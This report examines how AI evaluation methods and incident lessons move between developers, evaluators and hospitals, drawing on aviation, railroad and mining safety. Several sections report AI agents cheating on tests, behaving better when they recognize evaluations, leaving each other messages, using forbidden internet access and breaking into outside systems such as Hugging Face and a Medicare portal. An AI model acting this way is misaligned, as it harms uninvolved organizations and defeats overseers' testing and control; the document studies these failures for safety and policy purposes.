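METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. A company that copied the tasks without the rule on cheating could honestly report a figure 24 times METR's. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so even a small change to the wording could change the score.

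Tests can also become less reliable as models get better at recognizing them. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognizes. If it recognizes one test in five, evaluators will see rule-breaking in 8% of runs. If the next model behaves just as badly in real tasks but recognizes four tests in five, evaluators will see rule-breaking in only 2% of runs and may conclude that the company has fixed most of the problem.

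This makes some recent good news hard to interpret. When UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) replayed a scenario in which a model had attacked real people's software, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. But Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or recognized as many and mentioned it less.

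Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators not to ignore bad behavior just because a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. In their replications, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned, on faulty grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Counting such runs may make a model look worse than it is if it misbehaves only when it correctly believes it is in a game, but leaving them out would discard much of the evidence.

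UK AISI used to give models internet access as standard in its cyber tests but no longer does, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An organization that copied the older setup will keep running the riskier version unless someone tells it about the change.

### Companies testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards so that the other could test the model itself and not just the filters around it.

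Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests worked on each other's models, but the scores were hard to compare. Both companies warned against treating the results as a fair ranking, because each knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and got more wrong.

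Which of two models is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a cautious model gets 25 right and 5 wrong and refuses the rest, while a bolder one gets 55 right and 35 wrong. If only right answers count, the bolder model scores higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, both score 20, and if it loses two, the cautious model scores 15 and the bolder one −15. The same test might therefore lead a marketing department to choose the bolder model and a hospital pharmacy to choose the cautious one.

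Each company also chose which of its tests to run, and companies tend to test for the problems they already worry about. This helps the other company, which may never have looked for those problems. But a company that publishes a rival's weaknesses can seem to be advertising its own product, which is one reason to use an outside evaluator.

### Outside evaluators as carriers

METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with UK AISI, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Its staff see how several competing companies work, although confidentiality limits what they can pass on.

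METR, a safety research group, used the same evaluation method at Anthropic and then at OpenAI. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an Anthropic employee had started the collaboration, and METR hoped to run similar exercises at other companies. Seven months later, in October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise of the same kind at OpenAI, which a METR employee carried out with someone from Redwood Research, another safety research group. They also found new vulnerabilities. We don't know whether OpenAI agreed because Anthropic had done it first.

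The best record of a company acting on an evaluator's advice is from 2025, when OpenAI was about to release gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's researchers retrained it for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become. METR (2025) reviewed their method and made 17 recommendations.

ProtocolQA is a set of questions about laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests, so ProtocolQA could largely determine whether a new model counted as high-risk. The version in use turned out to overestimate performance. After METR asked for more checks, OpenAI corrected the test and reran all the models on it.

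OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17 recommendations. By METR's count, it carried out five of the seven on drawing out the model's abilities but only two of the six on additional tests. OpenAI had ruled out in advance anything that would take more than 14 business days, so the adoption rate covers only advice that could be followed quickly.

METR asked what score would make a model high-risk. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally before testing but did not share them. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders can repeat a test but can't check whether the company responded to the result as planned.

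### A sepsis model on other people's patients

Hospitals faced the same problems earlier, with simpler AI. Epic, which sells electronic records software to many American hospitals, also sold a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

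Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital had chosen, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

Much of the difference came from timing. When the researchers also counted risk scores from up to three hours after clinicians had recognized the sepsis, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. By then a doctor may have ordered antibiotics or blood tests, and if the model uses those orders as inputs, its score partly reflects what the doctor already thinks. The same model could therefore look good or poor on the same patients, depending on a detail of the method that a hospital buyer would probably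 never read.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was responding by changing the model's definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it.

### Why a test passed elsewhere is not enough

Even with an agreed definition, a model that performs identically in two hospitals can be useful in one and a nuisance in the other. The share of alarms that are correct is

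$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi+(1-c)(1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, $c$ is the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone, and $\pi$ is the share of patients who develop sepsis. At Michigan, $s$ was 0.33, $c$ was 0.83 and $\pi$ was about 0.07, so roughly one alarm in eight was correct. In a small hospital where only 2% of patients develop sepsis, the same model would be right about once in 26 alarms, and nurses would soon learn to ignore it.

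A model rarely performs identically at different sites. In *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023) compared nine hospitals in one network and found that Epic's model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Since results differ even within one network, a vendor's figure from other hospitals in other years can only be a starting point.

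The best national figures come from *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, January 2025), which used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. Of the 65% that used predictive models, 79% got models from their records software supplier. Only 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias. About a quarter of all the hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy. Local testing was more common in hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger system.

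A newer report from the federal health IT office, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. About four in five of these said they evaluated it for accuracy, and about three in four for bias. Part of this apparently rapid improvement could come from differences in how the two analyses counted hospitals that had tested only some of their models. Both rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the tests were or whether a bad result led anyone to switch a model off. They also contain little information about newer tools such as AI note-writers.

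Small hospitals test less partly because they have less money and partly because they have too few patients. A hospital needs around 100 sepsis cases to estimate, within about nine percentage points, the share of cases that a model catches. At Michigan's sepsis rate, that takes about 1,400 hospital stays, which a large hospital has in weeks. At a 2% rate, it takes 5,000 stays. A hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need two and a half years to reach that number, and Epic may have changed the model by then.

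Shared software can reduce the work of testing a model, but it can't make up for having too few patients. In 2024 Epic released seismometer, a free program that hospitals can use to test models on their own records. Getting the test from the company that sells the model is convenient, but Michigan's experience suggests that hospitals should decide for themselves when sepsis begins. Several small hospitals could pool their patient data to get an answer sooner, but the average result may not fit any one of them.

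### Who may talk to whom

Michigan's researchers could use their own hospital's records, but an outsider who wants to test an unreleased AI model must get access from the company that built it, and usually signs a confidentiality agreement.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and changed no conclusions because of it, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. At OpenAI's request, METR also removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper from its review of gpt-oss before publishing it.

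METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, a study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the published report, but they could redact information about themselves. Until they approved the use of their information, they could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, so we can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, partly to protect its relationships with them. That probably helped get four rivals into one study, but a company that monitors its agents badly would learn most from a comparison with one that monitors them well.

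The informal side of this work came into dispute in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during its outside investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In a joint letter, the three fired researchers denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR and said they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving auditors less access. Balesni had also been working with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. According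 to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

OpenAI says an investigation found the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It described a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details, and it has not linked the dismissals to contact with METR. Wang's account doesn't link her dismissal to METR either. She says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

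The accounts of Korbak's dismissal may conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI could regard a message to METR as mishandled information while Korbak regarded it as part of his job. Outsiders cannot judge this without knowing what he sent and what the policy allowed.

In September, before the dismissals, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI about reports that the company may have limited the independent audit of the Hugging Face incident. The investigators had first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but their narrow access widened when they returned twice at the company's invitation.

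The dismissals could slow the spread of methods even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Much of what an evaluator needs to know, such as why a test gives odd results or which logs to look at, comes from conversations that no contract lists. Employees who don't know what their former colleagues did wrong may decide to answer fewer of evaluators' questions. METR published its attack on OpenAI's monitoring systems on October 22, three weeks after the dismissals became public, but its testers may have finished their work at the company before then, so the slowdown is still only a prediction.

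## How lessons from incidents move between organizations

Organizations rarely learn from each other's accidents as quickly as Anthropic did after OpenAI disclosed, on July 21, 2026, that its agents had broken into servers at Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own test records, and within another day it had found three cases in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems.

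For an accident at one organization to change what another does, somebody has to notice it, report it, find the cause and share the findings, and then somebody at the other organization has to act. If each of these five steps succeeded 70% of the time (an invented figure), about one accident in six would lead to a change at the other organization. A law that made everyone report would raise that only to about one in four, because the other four steps could still fail.

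Many lessons are lost before they leave the organization. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recounts a study of nursing care by Tucker and Edmondson (2003), which concluded that hospitals were not learning from the daily problems their staff ran into. Fear of blame is one reason. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2% to 5% of failures in their organizations deserved blame, but that people treated 70% to 90% as if they did.

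### Learning from other people's accidents

Train wrecks leave long official records, so researchers can check whether railroads learn from each other's wrecks. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, used the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and compared each railroad's accident rate with the rate it aspired to. Railroads far from that rate learned less from their own experience, and more from other companies' experience, than railroads close to it did. The researchers suggest that managers near their target make small improvements to existing practices, while managers surprised by their results search more widely. If AI deployers behave the same way, a hospital that is content with its AI tool is unlikely to read about another hospital's problems with it.

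Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and years to study how lessons from accidents spread. Railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. They learned mostly through outside agencies, which recommended changes after investigating particular wrecks, and through regulators, who acted on patterns across many wrecks. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own."

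Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, found that American coal mines also learned from disasters at other mines. The data covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. According to a summary from BYU, Madsen's university, a fatal accident lowered the chance of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years, and at any other American mine by only 2.5% to 3%. But in an industry with 1,000 equally dangerous mines, a 2.5% fall in risk at every other mine would prevent about 30 times as many accidents as an 85% fall at the first.

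The effect on other mines grew stronger three or four years after an accident, which Madsen thinks was probably due to tougher regulation. This explanation fits the railroad results, and it means that mines may have become more careful without learning anything new about safety. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, treat a disaster near a mine as raising the cost of the mine's own future accidents, and a mine can respond to that cost without learning from the disaster.

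A mine also lost the safety gains that followed a fatal accident, and five years later it was as dangerous as before. Madsen points to the industry's 37% annual staff turnover, which after five years would leave only a tenth of the workers from the time of the accident. A minor accident lowered the chance of a fatal one by 7%, but only for one year.

Madsen and Desai (2010) analyzed more than 4,600 orbital launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail afterward. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success.

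Even an organization's own failures can teach it little when they are small. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch and came home safely, and NASA barely investigated. After foam loss destroyed Columbia and killed its crew in early 2003, investigators recommended 29 changes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that near misses are harder to learn from than obvious failures because they look like successes.

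Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, found that failures and near-failures in an American commercial bank's own area, including those of savings institutions, did more for its survival than distant ones. Banks seem to learn most from nearby incidents, but they may also benefit because they pick up a failed local competitor's customers. Near-failures are a better test of learning, because a bank that recovers stays in business and keeps many of its customers.

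Managers may learn less from another company's error when it closely resembles ones they already know about. Mitsuhashi (2012) found this when studying errors at Japanese companies that run nuclear plants. So familiarity with a type of mistake can be part of why an organization repeats it.

Some of this evidence relies on a common method that has a serious statistical problem. The method predicts an organization's next failure from its running totals of past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests it on 1,000 random events, each with a 1% chance of failure, so there is nothing to learn. Each past failure still appeared to lower the chance of another by three percentage points.

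Equations that predict failure from running totals of past successes and failures can make organizations appear to learn from failure even if they haven't. The total of successes keeps rising until the next failure, so successes seem to lead to failure. The equation then gives past failures a negative weight to keep the overall rate right, and this looks like learning. Baum and Dahlin's railroad study and Madsen and Desai's rocket study used similar equations. The critique of these equations did not rerun either study, and their extra control variables may have reduced the problem. But a method less prone to this error, applied to liver transplants, found little sign that failures improved later operations.

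Findings about learning from others are probably less affected, because one railroad's wrecks can't create this pattern in another railroad's record. But they have a different weakness, because the cumulative number of wrecks in an industry rises every year and so can correlate with anything else that changes steadily, such as better brakes. I would put more weight on the agreement between the railroad and mine findings about outside agencies than on the size of any one effect.

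### Why pilots report their mistakes

Aviation has the best-known system for moving lessons between organizations. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no routine way to warn TWA's.

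The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics now write to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts call back if something is unclear, then remove names and other identifying details. They warn whoever can fix the problem and publish reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

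Reporting also protects the person who does it. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it generally won't impose a fine or suspend the license, provided that the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose and has had no violation in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents whether or not anyone volunteers information, so the confidential system adds reports of near misses to what those investigations already provide.

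Its main weakness is that reports are voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. Railroads have tried a similar scheme for close calls. The Federal Railroad Administration says this and other experiments had positive results but were limited in scope.

AI developers would have trouble copying the anonymity of pilots' incident reports. With hundreds of thousands of pilots, an unnamed report is hard to trace, but if an unnamed developer reported that its agents had broken into a site for sharing AI models, readers would have only a handful of companies to suspect. Organizations that deploy AI could copy the anonymity more easily. Thousands of hospitals use the same few note-writing tools, so a hospital could report that a tool had invented a patient's allergy without revealing which hospital it was, and ten such reports would point to a fault in the tool. A 2005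 federal law already protects the confidentiality of reports that American hospitals send to approved patient safety organizations.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and a shared evaluator

OpenAI's staff were best placed to learn from its agents, but the company missed or failed to act on several warnings before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May, one team saw agents leaving each other messages and using internet access they weren't supposed to have. On July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared service, a security team made repairs and the tests resumed, but the leaders of that response didn't know what the messages meant. Within a week, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

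One lesson did spread quickly. By July 8, OpenAI had told JFrog, which makes the software behind the shared service, about a flaw that the agents had used. A software maker can fix a flaw for all its customers, but no one can do the same with a lesson about how agents behave, so each company has to adopt it separately.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the breach the next day. It published its first notice on July 21 and promised a fuller report within weeks.

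Anthropic acted on OpenAI's disclosure without waiting for the full report. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the disclosure prompted a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. The tests were supposed to have no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps run them, had left the connection open. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, the day the review began.

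Those six runs would have been hard to find by spot checks. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, and if it had sampled 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of catching at least one of the six. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests and had broken into a real website, according to OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI had itself prompted the search that probably led to this discovery, which came eight days after OpenAI's first notice. Meta then confirmed a similar incident, which an Irregular spokesperson traced to the same test environment, according to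 ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*.

An evaluator that works for several rivals can spread a lesson to all of them at once, but it can also spread the same mistake, as Irregular did.

### The British test that started four days later

UK AISI began a cyber test on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organizations, and one had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found no resulting harm.

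The warning may not have seemed relevant to UK AISI because OpenAI had described an escape from a sealed environment, while UK AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. The institute wrote that it had once judged the risk acceptable and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It told OpenAI on August 3 and published its account the next day.

| Incident | Who found it, and when | When others heard | Known change elsewhere |
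|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face by July 16, OpenAI on July 19–20 | July 21 | Anthropic reviewed its tests and stopped them |
| Claude in three organizations' systems, from April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Irregular on July 27, the public on July 30 | Irregular added safeguards |
| UK AISI's cyber test, July 25–28 | UK AISI, July 28 | OpenAI on August 3, the public on August 4 | Anthropic set practices for outside testers |
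| OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal, June | Not public | Australian government in September | None known |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases, mostly May and June | OpenAI | September and October | None known |

By the end of August, several organizations had drawn similar lessons. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test behind the Hugging Face breach. These were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another, which suggests that impossible tasks lead agents to look for ways around the rules. UK AISI, which had set up some tasks incorrectly, now checks that each task can be solved as intended.

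*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the same check among the practices Anthropic asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Testers should also watch each run as it happens and block internet access unless a test needs it. They should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than telling it that it has no access. Claude had believed a statement that it had no access and mistaken real systems for part of the exercise.

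These practices will probably spread because Anthropic controls access to the models, so their adoption will be closer to coercion than to learning. Anthropic learned partly from details OpenAI published, which it used to build simulations of the breach for its own tests.

### Getting the cause right

A quick disclosure can warn other organizations, but it can get the cause wrong. On July 30, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. A month later, it said they also reflected two problems in the models, which explained away signs that a target was real and were willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A company that had read only the first account might have fixed its internet settings and nothing else.

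The scope of an investigation matters for the same reason. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators spent six days at the company, as Pacifici (2026) notes in an excerpt from their account. That week includes the attack on Hugging Face, but not the late-May warning or most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI covered both in its own report, but an independent check of the omitted events would have been the most useful to outsiders who want to know why a warning failed to reach the right people.

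### Slower and quieter disclosures

The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." For about three months, neither the agency that ran the portal nor other agencies with similar systems could have learned from the breach. No company appears to have announced a change in response.

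On September 16, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, along with six reports, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 reports by mid-October. Most of the cases dated from May or June, so other companies heard of them three to five months after they happened.

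Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior. The available dates don't show whether it copied OpenAI. Regular reports make disclosure routine, but if Mitsuhashi's finding holds for AI companies, readers may give later cases less attention than the first. A list of cases grouped by cause, with the safeguard that would have stopped each one, would be more useful than a series of stories.

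### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Kara, 2026), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

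The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and its code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But as Kara points out, the EU does not require an independent investigation, or that developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

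In California, the problem comes earlier, because nobody had to report the recent incidents. Kara observes that the public learned of them from independent researchers, government testers, the companies themselves and the companies whose systems the agents had entered.

Kara recommends that the laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. All the July incidents in the table happened during tests. Other proposals would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, require companies to keep specified records, and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI linked its own agents to the breach. Kara also wants developers to plan repairs and regulators to check that developers carry them out.

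If a company's agents probe the limits of a test environment thousands of times a week, a law that required a near-miss report on each attempt would overwhelm the regulator. Aviation has analysts who sort such reports, but a state office with a few staff would need a narrower definition of a near miss, for example only cases in which an agent reached a system outside the company.

SB 53 doesn't cover schools. If a school's chatbot reveals a student's records, that law doesn't require the school to tell anyone, though privacy law may.

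### Sharing by agreement

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The information they exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. Anthropic's July 2026 account credits OpenAI's public notice, not the agreement.

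A private channel should work well for sharing details that would help attackers, but it leaves out hospitals, cities and smaller developers, so they can't learn from its warnings.

On October 28, 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for sharing incident reports between countries at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted. The European Commission and 22 countries took part. According to AsiaOne, interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and what to share, then test secure ways to exchange the information before considering anything larger. Wong compared the idea with aviation and noted that users of AI also run into near misses that existing rules don't cover.

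The pilot could reach deployers, which most other proposals leave out. But governments can share only what they know. If Singapore had run the pilot last summer, California would have had no report on Hugging Face to share, and Australia would have had nothing on its Medicare portal until September. Common categories would help most if countries also wrote them into their reporting rules.

### When it pays to stay silent

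Suppose that admitting an incident costs a company $5 million in lawyers and lost customers, and that hiding it costs $20 million if someone finds out (the numbers are invented). A company that cared only about money would disclose when it thought the chance of discovery was above 25%. A safe harbor, a rule that protects those who report promptly from some penalties, might cut the cost of disclosure to $1 million, and the company would then disclose when the chance was above 5%. Making agents easier to trace would also encourage disclosure, by raising the chance of discovery.

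Disclosing an incident can bring legal demands. CyberScoop reported that in August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand more details about the breach, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Other companies' lawyers may decide it is safer to say less. The demands may also have led OpenAI to say more, though it had already promised a full report before the letter.

Fear of lawsuits can also affect whether evidence survives. ComplexDiscovery notes that once a company expects a lawsuit, its duty to preserve evidence may cover records of what an agent did. A company with no rule about keeping such records could protect itself by deleting them early, and then nobody could find the cause of an incident. This is a good argument for Kara's proposal to specify which records developers must keep.

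Some reasons for secrecy are better. Anthropic planned to publish one lightly redacted record of its incidents and withheld the others to protect the organizations its models had entered. Those organizations did nothing wrong, and a detailed account might reveal their weaknesses to attackers.

The effect of disclosure on an organization's reputation is harder to predict. Two of the organizations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed, so Anthropic might have kept quiet without being found out, but it told them anyway. It also disclosed after OpenAI, when a second report was less surprising, and its post lists how its incidents differed from OpenAI's. METR later disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key to public models. Each organization stands out less as more of them disclose, which may be the strongest reason to expect disclosure to spread.

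A safe harbor can also protect careless companies. A company that knew its tests were unsafe could run them anyway, report the damage and escape a fine. Aviation's safe harbor avoids much of this by excluding accidents and deliberate violations, and one for AI could do the same. It could cover near misses reported within days, protect the company only from regulators' penalties, and let anyone harmed by the incident sue.

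Kara proposes piloting safe harbors before relying on them. A good measure of success would be the share of incidents that someone outside the company, such as the victim or a journalist, discovers first. That share should fall if the protection works. The number of reports would be a poor measure, since a company could send in hundreds of trivial ones.

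## When adoption is only on paper

A company that sends its regulator hundreds of trivial incident reports has adopted incident reporting without making anyone safer. In a 1977 article, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how this happens. Parents, funders and accreditors can rarely judge a school's teaching or a hospital's medicine directly, so they look for the departments, job titles and procedures they expect a proper school or hospital to have. Some of these don't help with the work, or even get in its way, but the organization keeps them because it needs the approval, and lets its staff carry on as before.

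Meyer and Rowan used the term "decoupling" for adoption that is only on paper. They noticed that decoupled organizations avoid close inspection and count things that reveal little, such as patients treated instead of patients cured. This can happen without anyone lying because, as Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) point out in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, even insiders may believe that the official procedures work in a large organization that keeps poor track of outcomes.

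### When shallow compliance pays

Suppose a safety practice costs an organization 100 to carry out and 10 to adopt on paper, and that getting caught with only the paper costs it 500 (all the numbers are invented). If $q$ is the chance of getting caught, the paper version costs $10+500q$ on average. An organization that cares only about money will choose it when

$$q<\frac{100-10}{500}=0.18$$

At a 10% chance of getting caught, shallow compliance costs 60 on average, and at 30% it costs 160.

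The organization could also adopt nothing and save the 10, but outsiders can spot a missing policy more easily than one that nobody follows. Writing a policy is worth the 10 if it lowers the chance of getting caught by more than 2 percentage points. A weak check can therefore get many organizations to write a policy without getting any of them to follow it.

An organization that deploys an AI system often can't make it safer, because a vendor controls the model. Burnat and Davidson (2026) model this situation in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*. The vendor first decides how open to make its system to checks and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer buys the system if it is open enough to meet a required minimum, then decides how closely to monitor it. A regulator can penalize the vendor for harm only if there is evidence, which both openness and monitoring produce.

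The vendor stops at exactly the required minimum, because any more openness would cost money and help build a case against it. Once the deployer has organized its work around the system, it can't easily leave, so evidence of a problem is less useful to it and it monitors less. The vendor then has less reason to reduce harm. The amount of harm reduction it chooses is

$$e^*=\frac{\lambda F}{k_e}\,(H+\Delta)$$

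where $\lambda F$ is the size of the penalty, $k_e$ is how expensive it is to reduce harm, $H$ is the pressure from evidence that the vendor's openness and the deployer's monitoring produce, and $\Delta$ is the pressure from independent audits. In the paper's example, a system with no safety work has a 60% chance of causing harm:

| Setting | Harm reduction, in percentage points | Remaining chance of harm |
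|---|---|---|
| Leaving the vendor is expensive, no independent audits | 23 | 37% |
| Leaving is cheap, no independent audits | 33 | 27% |
| Leaving is cheap, strong independent audits | 60 | 0% |

The vendor meets the same minimum in all three settings, so a buyer who looks only at the documents can't tell them apart. Documentation rules still help in this model to the extent that outsiders can use the documents to prove something. If the required openness rises from 0.2 to 0.5 on the model's scale of 0 to 1, the chance of harm in the first setting falls from 37% to about 19%, because a more open system produces more evidence.

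Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative, and their model has a single vendor that decides once. They warn that independent audits can become ceremonial, since the auditor and the audited company may both want the audit to look rigorous.

### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses and labeling AI-generated images. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept the commitments.

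Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the judgments, and the team settled the rest.

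Companies scored best where a visible act was enough. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Labeling AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no images or audio got full marks.

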